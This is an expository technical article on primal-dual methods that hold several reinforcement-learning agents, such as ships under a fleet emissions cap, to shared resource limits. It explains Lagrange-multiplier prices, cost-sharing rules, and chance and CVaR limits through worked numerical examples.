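# Primal-dual methods for shared resource limits in multi-agent reinforcement learning

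## Several learners under one limit

Suppose a shipping company must keep the total annual emissions of its fifty ships under a cap, and a separate learning program controls each ship. Each program receives data on its own ship's fuel use but not on the fleet's total. The fleet can exceed the cap even if one ship burns very little fuel, so a program can't determine from its own data whether its ship can speed up or should slow down.

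In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn at the same time in one environment. The usual way to hold them to a joint limit is a primal-dual method, which Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the main strategy in the literature. Such a method penalises every agent for each unit of the resource it uses. It raises the penalty per unit when total use exceeds the limit and lowers it when total use is below the limit. This penalty per unit is a Lagrange multiplier, a term from the theory of constrained optimisation.

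*EcoFair-CH-MARL* (Alqithami, 2026) simulates such a fleet, with 50 vessels and 16 ports, using recorded ship-tracking signals. The full state includes the fleet's cumulative emissions, but each vessel observes only local information, such as its own motion, nearby queues and the local weather. Electric cars charging on one local grid and robots sharing a warehouse's facilities have the same problem.

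### Reinforcement learning with one agent

An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. For a ship, the state might include position, fuel and weather, the action might be a speed, and the reward might be freight income minus fuel costs. The agent's policy maps each state to the probabilities of the possible actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe learning as a loop in which the agent acts, receives a reward and updates its policy. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

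The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards over time. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This keeps an endless sum finite and favours early rewards. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The agent then in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

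The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards the policy collects from each starting state. When the policy is a neural network, a policy gradient method uses sampled experience to estimate how this sum would change with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to increase it. This makes actions that turned out well more probable. Because the rewards from a single run are noisy, many methods also train a critic, a second function that estimates the value of states or actions and makes the updates more stable. In these methods, the policy is called the actor.

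### Adding a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost c to every step alongside the reward r. For the ship, the cost is the tonnes it emits. The task is to

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, d is the limit, and E is the expectation over the randomness of the policy and of the environment. Cost and reward stay separate. The designer has to say how many tonnes to allow, and need not say what a tonne is worth in freight. Because the limit applies to an expectation, single runs can exceed it.

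Under a resource limit, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a ship faces the same situation at every step. It can sail fast, earning 3 and emitting 2, or slowly, earning 2 and emitting 1, and its emissions may average at most 1.5 per step. Always sailing fast breaks the limit, while always sailing slowly earns 2 per step and leaves part of the allowance unused. The best policy chooses between the two speeds with equal probability at each step, which emits 1.5 and earns 2.5 on average. An ordinary Markov decision process, which has no such limit, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

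In the toy case one number, the share of steps at high speed, fixes both the earnings and the emissions. The occupancy measure extends that idea to any number of states and actions. For a policy π it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Early steps weigh more than late ones. As Tabas and colleagues show, the measure approaches the distribution of starting states when γ goes to 0, and the system's long-run behaviour (if it settles down) when γ goes to 1.

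With these shares in hand, the expected discounted reward is a weighted sum:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) r(s, a).

The expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both sums are linear in μ, because r(s, a) and c(s, a) are fixed and the policy affects the sums only through μ. But they are not linear in the policy, because each choice also affects which states come later. If a ship sails fast with probability p at each step, and catches a certain cargo only after two fast steps in a row, its expected earnings from that cargo grow with p².

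A table of shares is achievable only if the time spent in each state matches the share of runs that begin there plus the discounted flow from other states. These balance conditions are linear too, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which reliable solution methods exist. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out this form and recovers a policy from the table by dividing each action's share in a state by that state's total share. The policy can take any action in states it never reaches. For a fleet or a power grid, the table would be far too large to write down, so learning methods adjust the policy's weights directly. The linear form matters mainly for theory, because it explains why a single price can be enough to solve a constrained problem with one decision-maker.

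### From one agent to many

With N agents, the environment responds to the joint action, the combination of what all of them do. Each agent i has its own policy, and usually sees only its own observation. The policies are independent when each agent randomises on its own, with no shared random signal, so that the probability of a joint action is the product of N individual probabilities. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, define the constrained problem for this setting. Agent i has its own expected discounted reward Jᵢ, and every limit k takes the form

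Cₖ(π₁, …, π_N) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₖ,ₜ ] ≤ dₖ.

This looks like the CMDP condition, but all N policies now appear on the left-hand side.

A constraint is shared when it depends on the combined behaviour of several agents rather than on one agent's own. The wireless transmitters in *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) have private constraints. They cooperate to send as many packets as possible, but each has its own transmission budget and can check it by counting its transmissions. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, use a task in which three buildings draw electricity under one grid cap. A building that cuts its demand helps all three stay within the cap, but no building can tell from its own meter whether the district is within it.

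Agents under a shared limit may have a common goal or separate ones. In a cooperative team, they maximise one common reward. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) combines such a reward with one shared cost function and one budget per episode. Self-interested agents each maximise their own reward. In an example from Tabas and colleagues, each building tries to lower its own energy bill and keep its occupants comfortable, but the buildings' combined behaviour can disturb the voltage of the network that connects them. Each building would benefit if the others cut back instead, so the natural solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

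Limits also differ in how use adds up over time. A cumulative budget shrinks as the agents draw on it and does not refill, as with tonnes of emissions over a year. A capacity is available afresh at every moment, as with berths in a port: a ship that leaves frees its place for the next one. In the notation of de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, where cᵢ,ₜ is agent i's use at time t and L is the quantity available, the two conditions are

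budget: Σₜ Σᵢ cᵢ,ₜ ≤ L, and capacity: Σᵢ cᵢ,ₜ ≤ L for every t.

Their survey deals with planning, where agents already have a model of their environment, but learning agents face the same two kinds of limit. Under a budget, agents must track how much remains. A capacity doesn't require this, but it imposes a separate constraint at every time step, and a berth may be worth much more to a ship on a busy day than on a quiet one. Alqithami's fleet has both kinds of limit, with an emission cap over the whole horizon and limits on the berths and cranes in use at each port. Budgets and capacities can each be required to hold only on average or at every moment of every run.

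In many applications, the limit is the only thing that connects the agents. For example, one building's thermostat does not change the temperature next door. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, explicitly assume that each agent's actions affect only its own state, and that rewards and resource use are sums over the agents. Without the limit, the problem would split into N separate problems. The assumption suits computers that share bandwidth or vehicles that share charging points. It fails in traffic, where one vehicle's route lengthens another's journey, and at a congested port, where ships delay each other.

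### Training together and acting apart

One could treat the whole fleet as a single agent that observes everything and issues every order, but fifty ships with five speeds each have 5⁵⁰ joint actions, about 9 × 10³⁴, which is too many to handle. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone. This is simple and assumes little, but the agents can't see a joint total. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, reports that the most common arrangement lies between these extremes. Agents may use any centrally available information during training, but in operation each acts only on what it can observe itself.

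Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the full state is visible. A typical method trains one central critic on the joint state and uses it to update a separate actor for each agent. After training, the agents operate without the critic. A shared limit fits this scheme well because the simulator can add up all the agents' use. In the version that Tabas and colleagues adopt for buildings, a simulator or coordinator supplies the global state, the measured constraint values and the multipliers during training. Afterwards, the buildings exchange nothing in real time. Tabas and colleagues give privacy and missing infrastructure as the reasons, since even buildings with smart meters typically contact the utility only a few times a day.

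The arrangement has two weaknesses for shared limits. The computation needed for central training grows at least quadratically with the number of agents, according to Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, who put the practical maximum at tens of agents. And a policy that learned its share of the resource in a simulator cannot detect, once at sea, that the rest of the fleet is using more than it did in training.

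### Why a shared limit is harder than a private one

Suppose two ships share an emissions cap of 100 tonnes. The first emits 40 and the second 60, so the fleet complies. If the second ship's policy then changes and it emits 70, the fleet exceeds the cap, although the first ship has done nothing different. Whether 40 tonnes is acceptable for the first ship therefore depends on how much the second emits. Cao and colleagues make the general point that one learner's update shifts the set of permitted policies for all the others. With a private limit, that set stays fixed throughout training.

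An agent's expected return can also change while its own policy stays fixed, because the other agents are updating theirs. What it learned from earlier experience then goes out of date. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that this problem, called non-stationarity, invalidates the assumption behind convergence proofs for single agents. Agents that ignore it and learn as if they were alone may never converge, although the survey adds that they can do well enough in practice. A shared limit makes the problem more widespread because it causes agents to affect each other even when they otherwise would not.

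However, each agent is missing only a little information. To know whether it can use the resource, it needs to know only whether the others' total demand, a single number, leaves room. De Nijs and colleagues stress that it makes no difference which agents account for that demand. Still, agents can perform poorly without this information. In power-grid simulations by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, agents with no communication stayed within the grid's capacity only by postponing their demand indefinitely. The same trained policies met both the limit and the demand once neighbouring agents could exchange a single number, their current estimate of the price.

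An obvious remedy is to divide the cap in advance. If each of fifty ships receives a fixed quota, the shared constraint becomes fifty private ones, and no ship needs information about the others. De Nijs and colleagues call this preallocation and point out that it divides the cap when uncertainty is greatest, before anyone knows who will need what. A storm can hold one ship in port with most of its quota unused while another has to slow down for lack of a few tonnes, even though the fleet's cap would have allowed the second ship to use them. A common price allows this because no tonne is reserved for a particular ship, and each ship uses as much as is worth the price to it.

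## The multiplier as a price on the shared resource

To find a suitable common price, a primal-dual method moves the limit into the objective. Let J(π) be the agents' total expected discounted reward under the joint policy π, C(π) their total expected discounted use of the resource, and d the limit. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Each unit of use above the limit lowers L by λ, and each unit of slack raises it by λ. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough λ can make L arbitrarily low. If the policy meets the limit, L never falls below J(π), and it equals J(π) at λ = 0. The policy with the best worst case over all λ therefore solves the constrained problem.

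Writing out the discounted sums gives

L(π, λ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ] + λd.

The term λd is the same for every policy, so at a fixed price the agents only need to maximise the priced reward r − λc. This is an ordinary unconstrained learning problem, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Some methods also subtract the limit from the cost at every step. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) uses r − λ(c − limit) for long-run averages. This shifts every policy's average by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

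It remains to choose λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, define the dual function D(λ) as the highest value of L that any policy reaches at price λ. D(λ) is never below the best reward achievable within the limit, because policies that meet the limit still compete for the maximum and get a bonus for any slack. Each price thus gives an upper bound, and the lowest bound is the tightest. The slope of D at λ is d − C, where C is the use under the best policy at that price. A step downhill gives the update rule

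λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d)),

where η is the step size. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the price from becoming negative, which would pay agents to use the resource.

### Three plants under one cap

Suppose three plants share a resource with a cap of 9 units. A plant that uses u units gains b·u − u²/2, where b is 6, 5 and 4 for the three plants. The marginal gain is b − u, so without a price each plant uses b units, and together they use 15. At a price of λ per unit, each plant increases its use until b − u = λ, so it uses b − λ units and total use is 15 − 3λ.

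With η = 0.2 and a starting price of 0, the updates run as follows:

| Round | Price | Use by each plant | Total use | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6, 5, 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8, 3.8, 2.8 | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 4.32, 3.32, 2.32 | 9.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.872 | 4.128, 3.128, 2.128 | 9.384 | 0.384 |
| Eventually | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 0 |

Each update replaces λ with λ + 0.2(6 − 3λ) = 0.4λ + 1.2, which shrinks the distance to the final price of 2 by 60 percent. A smaller step would make this slower, and a step above 1/3 would make the price overshoot. Total use exceeds the cap in every round as the price rises toward 2, because a price that starts at zero can rise only in response to violations.

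At the final price of 2, the plants gain 16, 10.5 and 6, for a total of 32.5. Equal quotas of 3 units would give 31.5. Each plant's marginal gain from the resource is exactly 2 at this price, so moving a unit from one plant to another cannot raise the total. The dual function is 38.5 − 6λ + 1.5λ². It gives an upper bound of 34 at prices of 1 and 3, and reaches its minimum of 32.5 at a price of 2. This minimum equals the best total gain, a property called strong duality that not every multi-agent problem has.

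The plants do not need each other's values of b, because the price update depends only on their total use. *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (2020) uses this property to let each resource compute its price from its own load and broadcast that price to all agents, without a record of which agent chose what.

### What the final price means

The final price measures how much the agents would gain from a slightly higher cap. In the example, the best total gain under a cap of L units (for L between 3 and 15) is

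P(L) = 38.5 − (15 − L)²/6.

At L = 9 the slope of this curve is 2, the same as the final price. Economists call this slope a shadow price. Raising the cap by 0.1 adds about 0.198 to the total gain. Raising it by a full unit adds 1.83 rather than 2, because further use is worth less as the plants use more. The plants' owner would gain by buying a little more capacity at less than 2 per unit. Paternain and colleagues define the same curve for constrained reinforcement learning, as the best achievable reward for each setting of the limits, and their proof depends on its shape.

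The shadow price is measured in reward per unit of cost. If the plants' gains were in cents rather than dollars, the final price would be 200, but the plants would behave the same way. In a discounted problem, costs are discounted too, so a tonne emitted late in an episode counts for less than one emitted at the start. The multiplier can be read as a shadow price only once training has settled. Its value of 1.2 in the second round reflects the first round's excess and the step size, and is not a reliable measure of the value of capacity.

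If the cap were 16 instead of 9, the plants would never reach it, and extra capacity would be worth nothing to them. Starting from a price of 1, they would use 12 units, the update would cut the price to 0.2, and the next one would take it to 0. In general, at the solution either the agents use the whole allowance or the price is zero:

λ (C(π) − d) = 0.

This condition, called complementary slackness, also helps to pick out the right policy when several are equally good at the final price. In the earlier example of the ship with two speeds, both speeds have a priced reward of 1 at a price of 1, so any mixture of them maximises the Lagrangian, but only the equal mixture uses exactly the permitted 1.5. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, make the general point that a policy can be optimal at the right price without solving the constrained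 problem.

### One round of training

The plants in the example find their best response to each price immediately. Learning agents have to estimate everything from experience, and they usually improve their policies only a little before the price changes again. A typical round has four steps:

1. The agents run their current policies for a batch of episodes, while the simulator records every observation, action, reward and cost.
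2. The training program adds up the discounted cost in each episode and averages over the episodes. This gives an estimate Ĉ of total use.
3. It updates the price to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)).
4. It updates each agent's policy and critics. For every recorded action, it works out how much more reward and how much more cost followed than the critics predicted. These two differences are the reward advantage Aᵣ and the cost advantage A_c. The action becomes more probable if Aᵣ − λA_c is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

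*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this order. Tabas and colleagues run one episode per round and update the price last, which makes little difference because the rounds repeat.

Implementations often modify the price update. *SafeDiSTL* divides the excess by the limit, so that the step depends on the relative violation, and sets a maximum for the price. The maximum can stop a run of bad estimates from raising the price indefinitely, but it must be above the true shadow price. In the three-plant example, a maximum of 1.5 would keep total use at 10.5, above the limit of 9. Chen and colleagues find a safe maximum by taking any policy that stays strictly within the limit and dividing the most extra reward another policy could earn by the amount of the resource this one leaves unused. If all three plants shut down, they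 gain nothing and leave 9 units unused, and no policy can gain more than 38.5. The final price therefore cannot exceed 38.5/9, or about 4.3.

One could also change the price only after the agents have found the best policies for the current one. This matches the theory of the dual function more closely, but every price change starts another full learning problem. Chen and colleagues prove that one policy update per price update is enough in a single constrained Markov decision process. After T rounds, both the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are at most of order log(T)/√T, which is essentially as fast as earlier methods that solved the whole problem at every price. Their guarantee covers a weighted mixture of all the policies held during training, not the last policy.

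### Why proofs usually move the price slowly

The excess C − d gives the slope of the dual function only if the agents have found their best response to the current price λ. If they are still adapting to an older price, the measured excess can push λ too far. Each change in λ also changes the reward the agents are trying to maximise. If the price and the policies change at the same speed, each is adapting to the other while the other is still changing.

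In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) make the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Their proof requires step sizes that shrink over time and meet three conditions. The sum of the steps must be infinite, so that learning doesn't stall before it converges. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise in the estimates averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step must tend to zero. Steps at round k of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three conditions. By round 10,000, the policy's step is about 40 times the multiplier's. The policy then learns as if the multiplier were constant, and each multiplier update is based on a policy that has almost finished adjusting to the multiplier's current value.

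Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove convergence to a fixed point, which may be only a local optimum. To show that this point meets the limit, they also assume that every local minimum of the cost meets it. If a policy could get stuck at a cost above the limit, where no small change reduces the cost, this assumption would fail, and no price, however high, would bring the policy within the limit.

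Later work has adopted the same ordering. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that a slow multiplier captures overall trends in whether the policy can meet its constraint. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decaying learning rates that make the price change more slowly than the agents' value estimates. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) notes that designers can use any standard algorithm for the fast part and handle the constraint separately.

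The disadvantage of updating the price slowly, as Stooke and colleagues point out, is that agents may break the limit for a long time before the price is high enough to stop them. A proof doesn't always require the price to be updated more slowly than the policy. Chen and colleagues use the same step size for both, but they can do so only because their result concerns the mixture of policies.

### Critics and step sizes under a changing price

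A single critic can learn the value of the priced reward r − λc directly, as in the method of Tessler and colleagues. Its predictions become wrong whenever λ changes, even if no agent has changed its behaviour. But the value of a state s depends on the price in a very simple way:

V(s, λ) = Vᵣ(s) − λ V_c(s),

where Vᵣ is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards and V_c is the expected discounted cost. Suppose these are 50 and 20. When the price rises from 1 to 1.5, the correct value falls from 30 to 20. A single critic has to learn this from new data, while a pair of critics, one for reward and one for cost, gives the new value at once.

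Tabas and colleagues calculate that if the price λ varies randomly around some mean, then with one constraint, separate critics can reduce the mean squared prediction error by up to the variance of λ times the mean squared cost. The benefit is therefore largest when the price is unstable or the costs are high. In five training runs with two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the permitted region, separate critics led to safer policies throughout training. A single critic can instead take the current price as an extra input. This worked well in their simple prediction task, but it does not guarantee good predictions at prices the critic has not yet been trained on. Neither method helps when the policies change, since Vᵣ and V_c then change too.

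A high price causes another problem. The policy update follows the gradient of J − λC, and this gradient grows with λ. At λ = 50, an update that was a reasonable size at λ = 0 can become large enough to ruin the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(J − λC)/(1 + λ).

The best policy at a given price stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change which policy scores highest. The weights on reward and cost now add up to one. They are 1 and 0 at a price of 0, one half each at a price of 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 at a price of 9. However, the agents learn little about reward while the price is high. *SafeDiSTL* controls the size of the update in another way, by normalising the combined advantage Aᵣ − λA_c over each batch.

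Dividing by 1 + λ does not remove the dependence on units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right price λ is also ten times higher, and updates with the old step size take much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and show that training is then almost identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

### Charging for own use or for the team's total

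With several agents, a designer can apply the price in two obvious ways. The price can apply to agent i's own use, so that it learns from rᵢ − λcᵢ, or to everyone's use, so that it learns from rᵢ − λ(c₁ + … + c_N). According to Cao and colleagues, common practice is to apply the full price on the shared cost to every agent. Under either rule, the price update must use the total, because the limit applies to the total.

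Charging for own use is enough when the agents affect each other only through the limit. The Lagrangian is then a sum of separate terms:

L = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rᵢ,ₜ − λcᵢ,ₜ) ] + λd.

An agent's policy affects only its own term in L, so the agents together maximise L when each maximises its own priced reward. This requires the earlier assumptions that each agent's actions affect only its own state and that rewards and resource use are sums over the agents. Chen and colleagues also require independent starting states. Computation then grows only linearly with the number of agents. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) uses the same decomposition to train one small learning problem per agent. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) also writes the team's Lagrangian as a sum over agents, but notes that the common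 price still connects them, so its agents keep local estimates of that price.

When one agent's actions change how much another uses, charging each agent only for its own use can give it the wrong incentive. Suppose a ship can save 1 tonne of fuel by staying at its berth for an extra hour, but this makes another ship burn 3 more tonnes waiting outside the port. If each ship pays only for its own emissions, at a price of λ per tonne of fuel burned, staying saves the first ship λ but adds 2 tonnes to the fleet's total. Raising the price makes staying even more attractive. If the first ship pays for the fleet's total instead, staying costs it 2λ, so it has a reason to leave.

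However, a charge on the total is a noisy signal. If the fuel use of fifty ships varies independently and by similar amounts, the standard deviation of the fleet's total is about seven (√50) times that of a single ship. A ship therefore needs very roughly fifty times as many episodes to detect the effect of its own choices as it would if it were charged only for its own fuel. A critic that observes the whole fleet can remove the predictable part of the noise. The difficulty of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result is called the credit assignment problem.

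*Graph-Neural Multi-Agent Coordination for Distributed Access-Point Selection in Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2026) avoids global signals for this reason. Each agent controls one link between a mobile user and an access point in a wireless network. Agents serving the same user share a penalty when that user's service falls short, but they are not penalized for other users' shortfalls.

Charging everyone for the total also counts the same use several times. At the final price of 2, the three plants pay 8, 6 and 4 for their own use, or 18 altogether. If each pays for the total instead, the charges add up to 54. The plants still use 4, 3 and 2 units, because none of them can change the others' part of its bill. But their returns after charges are −2, −7.5 and −12, which makes it look as if each would be better off leaving, although all three gain from taking part.

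Training every plant on the sum of these priced rewards causes a serious problem, because each unit of use is then penalized by 3λ. The price λ settles at 2/3, a third of the shadow price, and with the old step size of 0.2 it oscillates as it converges: 0, 1.2, 0.24, 1.008.

Other methods keep the team's cost but divide it unequally. *SafeDiSTL* charges agents according to their influence on a violation. It traces the violation back through a differentiable simulator to each agent's action, and charges an agent more if its action could have changed the result more. In a test where three robots push a package past an obstacle, they delivered it without touching the obstacle in 35.6 percent of episodes under this rule, and in at most 5.6 percent under equal charges with the same cost measure. Equal charges did better in a traffic task where six regions control how many vehicles enter a shared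 centre. Drivers completed 79 percent as many trips as they did without any limit, against 71 percent under unequal charges, and the centre was rarely overloaded in either case. All six regions affect the centre in much the same way, which may be why there was little to gain from charging them differently. The method also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that steers the package away from the obstacle can be charged as much as one that pushes it closer.

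Cao and colleagues instead learn fixed shares that maximise the agents' total reward after a few further updates. They compared these with equal charges on four tasks with 3 to 400 agents, and the learned shares had the highest average reward in all four. In the three-building task, the comfort measure improved from −16,870 to −14,510, while electricity use above the grid cap barely changed and stayed within its budget. Giving each building its own multiplier made no difference, because all the multipliers started equal and responded to the same total.

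These results need some caution. The building comparison used only three training runs per method, and three of the six alternative settings Cao and colleagues tried for their method did worse than equal charges. In a harvesting task, the agents used only about half of the permitted cost. The price should then be zero by complementary slackness, so it is unclear why dividing the charge differently would matter.

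The theory does not favour unequal charges in a case like the three plants either. If the first plant bears half of the charge and the others a quarter each, the price still settles at 2, but the plants use 3, 3.5 and 2.5 units and their total gain falls from 32.5 to 31.75. The buildings probably benefited because they had not yet learned to maximise even their own reward. The two with the largest shares had been cooling too much, and the higher charge happened to make them use less electricity, which made them more comfortable.

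## Limits on the average and limits at every step

The price update depends only on the average discounted use minus the limit. Suppose a power line can carry 50 units, and the buildings on it draw 70 units in half of all hours and 30 in the other half. Their average use is 50, so the price does not change, even though the line is over capacity half the time.

Tabas and colleagues show that this is a general property of the method. They write the limit as C(x) ≤ 0, where x is the joint state of all agents and C(x) is the amount by which that state exceeds the limit. Whatever value the price settles at, the expected discounted sum of C(x) is at most zero. Low use at one step or in one run can therefore offset a violation at another step or in another run. This condition is much weaker than requiring C(x) ≤ 0 at every step.

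A limit on the average is sometimes enough. The survey by de Nijs and colleagues gives the example of an advertising budget for each of many similar periods, where underspending in one period can offset overspending in another. Similarly, a brief overload on a power grid may only heat the equipment, which does no harm if the load soon falls. But if the overload causes a blackout, lower load afterwards does not undo the harm.

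### Four kinds of limit

Suppose a hundred households share a line with a capacity of 50 units. In each hour, each household needs one unit with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and always draws it when needed. Mean use is 50 units, which is within the capacity. But the total varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 5 units, and it exceeds 50 in about 46 percent of hours.

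Let X be total use in an hour and L the capacity. A designer could mean any of these conditions by "stay within the capacity":

| Limit | Condition | The hundred households |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[X] ≤ L | Mean use is 50, so the limit holds |
| Chance | P(X > L) ≤ δ | Use exceeds 50 in 46 percent of hours |
| Tail risk | The mean of X in the worst share 1 − β of hours is at most a chosen bound | Use averages 58.8 in the worst tenth of hours |
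| Per-step | X ≤ L in every hour of every run | Use can reach 100 |

A chance limit restricts how often violations happen but not how large they are, so 51 units and 80 units count the same. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a tail-risk measure, accounts for the size of violations.

The per-step limit is much harder to meet. If 51 households decide independently and each has some chance of drawing a unit, all 51 will eventually draw in the same hour. A higher price makes violations rarer, but without communication, the only way to rule them out is to ensure that at most 50 households ever draw.

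### Why early steps count most

When costs are discounted, a limit on the average counts early steps more than later ones. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the weight. A policy that respected the limit for 459 steps and broke it at every step after that would be in violation for less than 1 percent of its discounted time.

Tabas and colleagues compare two measures of how far ahead such a limit reaches: the familiar planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the number of steps that carry all but a share ε of the weight. They prove that the two agree when ε is about 1/e, or 37 percent, and therefore describe every guarantee of this kind as "near-term".

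Discounting can defeat the purpose of a cumulative budget. If a fleet has an annual emission cap and makes one decision a day, then with γ = 0.99 a tonne on the last day counts a thirty-ninth as much as a tonne on the first. The ships could meet the discounted cap by postponing emissions. In episodes of fixed length, the designer can avoid this by not discounting emissions.

### Charging for how often or how badly agents exceed the limit

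Tabas and colleagues keep the primal-dual method and change only the cost. To enforce a chance limit, they replace C(x) at each step with

I[C(x) ≥ α] − δ,

where the indicator I is 1 if the excess is at least α and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is a probability, so the same price update now pushes the discounted probability of such an excess down to δ. For the hundred households, the designer would record a cost of 1 in every hour with use above 50 and allow an average of 0.01. The price would rise until the households left enough room.

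The price update becomes very noisy when δ is small. At a target of 1 percent, a batch of 1,000 hours contains only about ten violations, and chance alone often changes that count by three or more.

A designer who wants to bound the probability of breaking any of several limits needs an indicator that is 1 when at least one limit is broken. Tabas and colleagues instead define it as 1 only when all the limits are broken at once, which bounds a smaller probability than the one they intend.

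To control severity, they charge for the clipped excess:

max(0, C(x) − α) − δ.

If the average of this cost is at most zero, then CVaR is at most α + δ/(1 − β). For example, when β = 0.9, CVaR is the mean of C(x) over the worst tenth of cases. This is at most α plus the mean clipped excess in that tenth. The mean clipped excess over all cases is at most δ, so the mean within any tenth is at most 10δ.

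The bound depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 50 units, the households' clipped excess averages 1.99, which gives a bound of 69.9 on the mean use in the worst tenth of hours. With a threshold of 56, the clipped excess averages 0.28 and the bound is 58.8, which equals the true mean. The best threshold is the level that use exceeds in about a tenth of hours. This level isn't known before training, so Tabas and colleagues estimate it by training once with α = 0 and measuring it in test runs.

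Both charges were tested in the two-agent simulation also used to compare critics. Each agent earns more the closer it gets to its own target, but the shared limit requires the sum of the agents' position coordinates to be at most zero, so they cannot both reach their targets. In the chance test, α and δ were both 0.1. Over five training runs, the indicator charge led to a safe joint policy faster than the ordinary charge.

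In the CVaR test, with β = 0.9, the clipped charge brought the bound down to its target. The ordinary charge made the agents more cautious than necessary, which reduced their reward. So an average limit can be too strict as well as too loose, because it holds the mean excess at zero however much risk the designer would accept. At the end of training, the bound was within 3.7 percent of the measured CVaR with separate critics for reward and cost, and within 7.6 percent with a single critic. These results come from one small environment, and the guarantees cover discounted time rather than every step.

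Both charges are also hard to divide among many agents. Total use is a sum over the agents, so each can be charged for its own share, but an indicator or a clipped excess is not such a sum. One household's unit causes an overload only if at least 50 others are drawing at the same time, so no household can work out its part of the charge from its own meter. Charging everyone for the joint result brings back the problem of noisy signals. The unequal charges in *SafeDiSTL* are meant for such cases.

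### Safety margins

A designer can also keep the ordinary cost and set the limit in the price update below the capacity, at about 39 instead of 50. Each household then meets only 78 percent of its needs, so it draws a unit with probability 0.39. Mean use falls to 39, and the total exceeds 50 in just under 1 percent of hours, but the households give up 22 percent of their use.

This calculation requires the distribution of total use. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, derive a margin that does not. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent quantities can stray from its mean. For n agents that each use at most one unit, the chance of exceeding L is at most δ if mean use is at most

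L − √(n ln(1/δ)/2).

For the hundred households and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a target mean of 34.8. The actual chance of an overload at that mean is only about 0.06 percent, so the target is about four units lower than necessary. De Nijs and colleagues start from this safe target, compute the agents' policies and simulate them many times to see how often they exceed the real limit. They then relax the target in steps until violations are about as frequent as the designer allows.

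In a simulated advertising problem with 1,000 customers and one budget, policies that met the budget only on average overspent about half the time. The relaxed margin made overspending much less frequent, with very little loss of reward. Large groups need proportionally smaller margins because independent fluctuations in their members' use partly cancel. For example, if 10,000 households share a capacity of 5,000, keeping mean use at about 4,884, or 2.3 percent below capacity, is enough to limit the chance of exceeding capacity to 1 percent.

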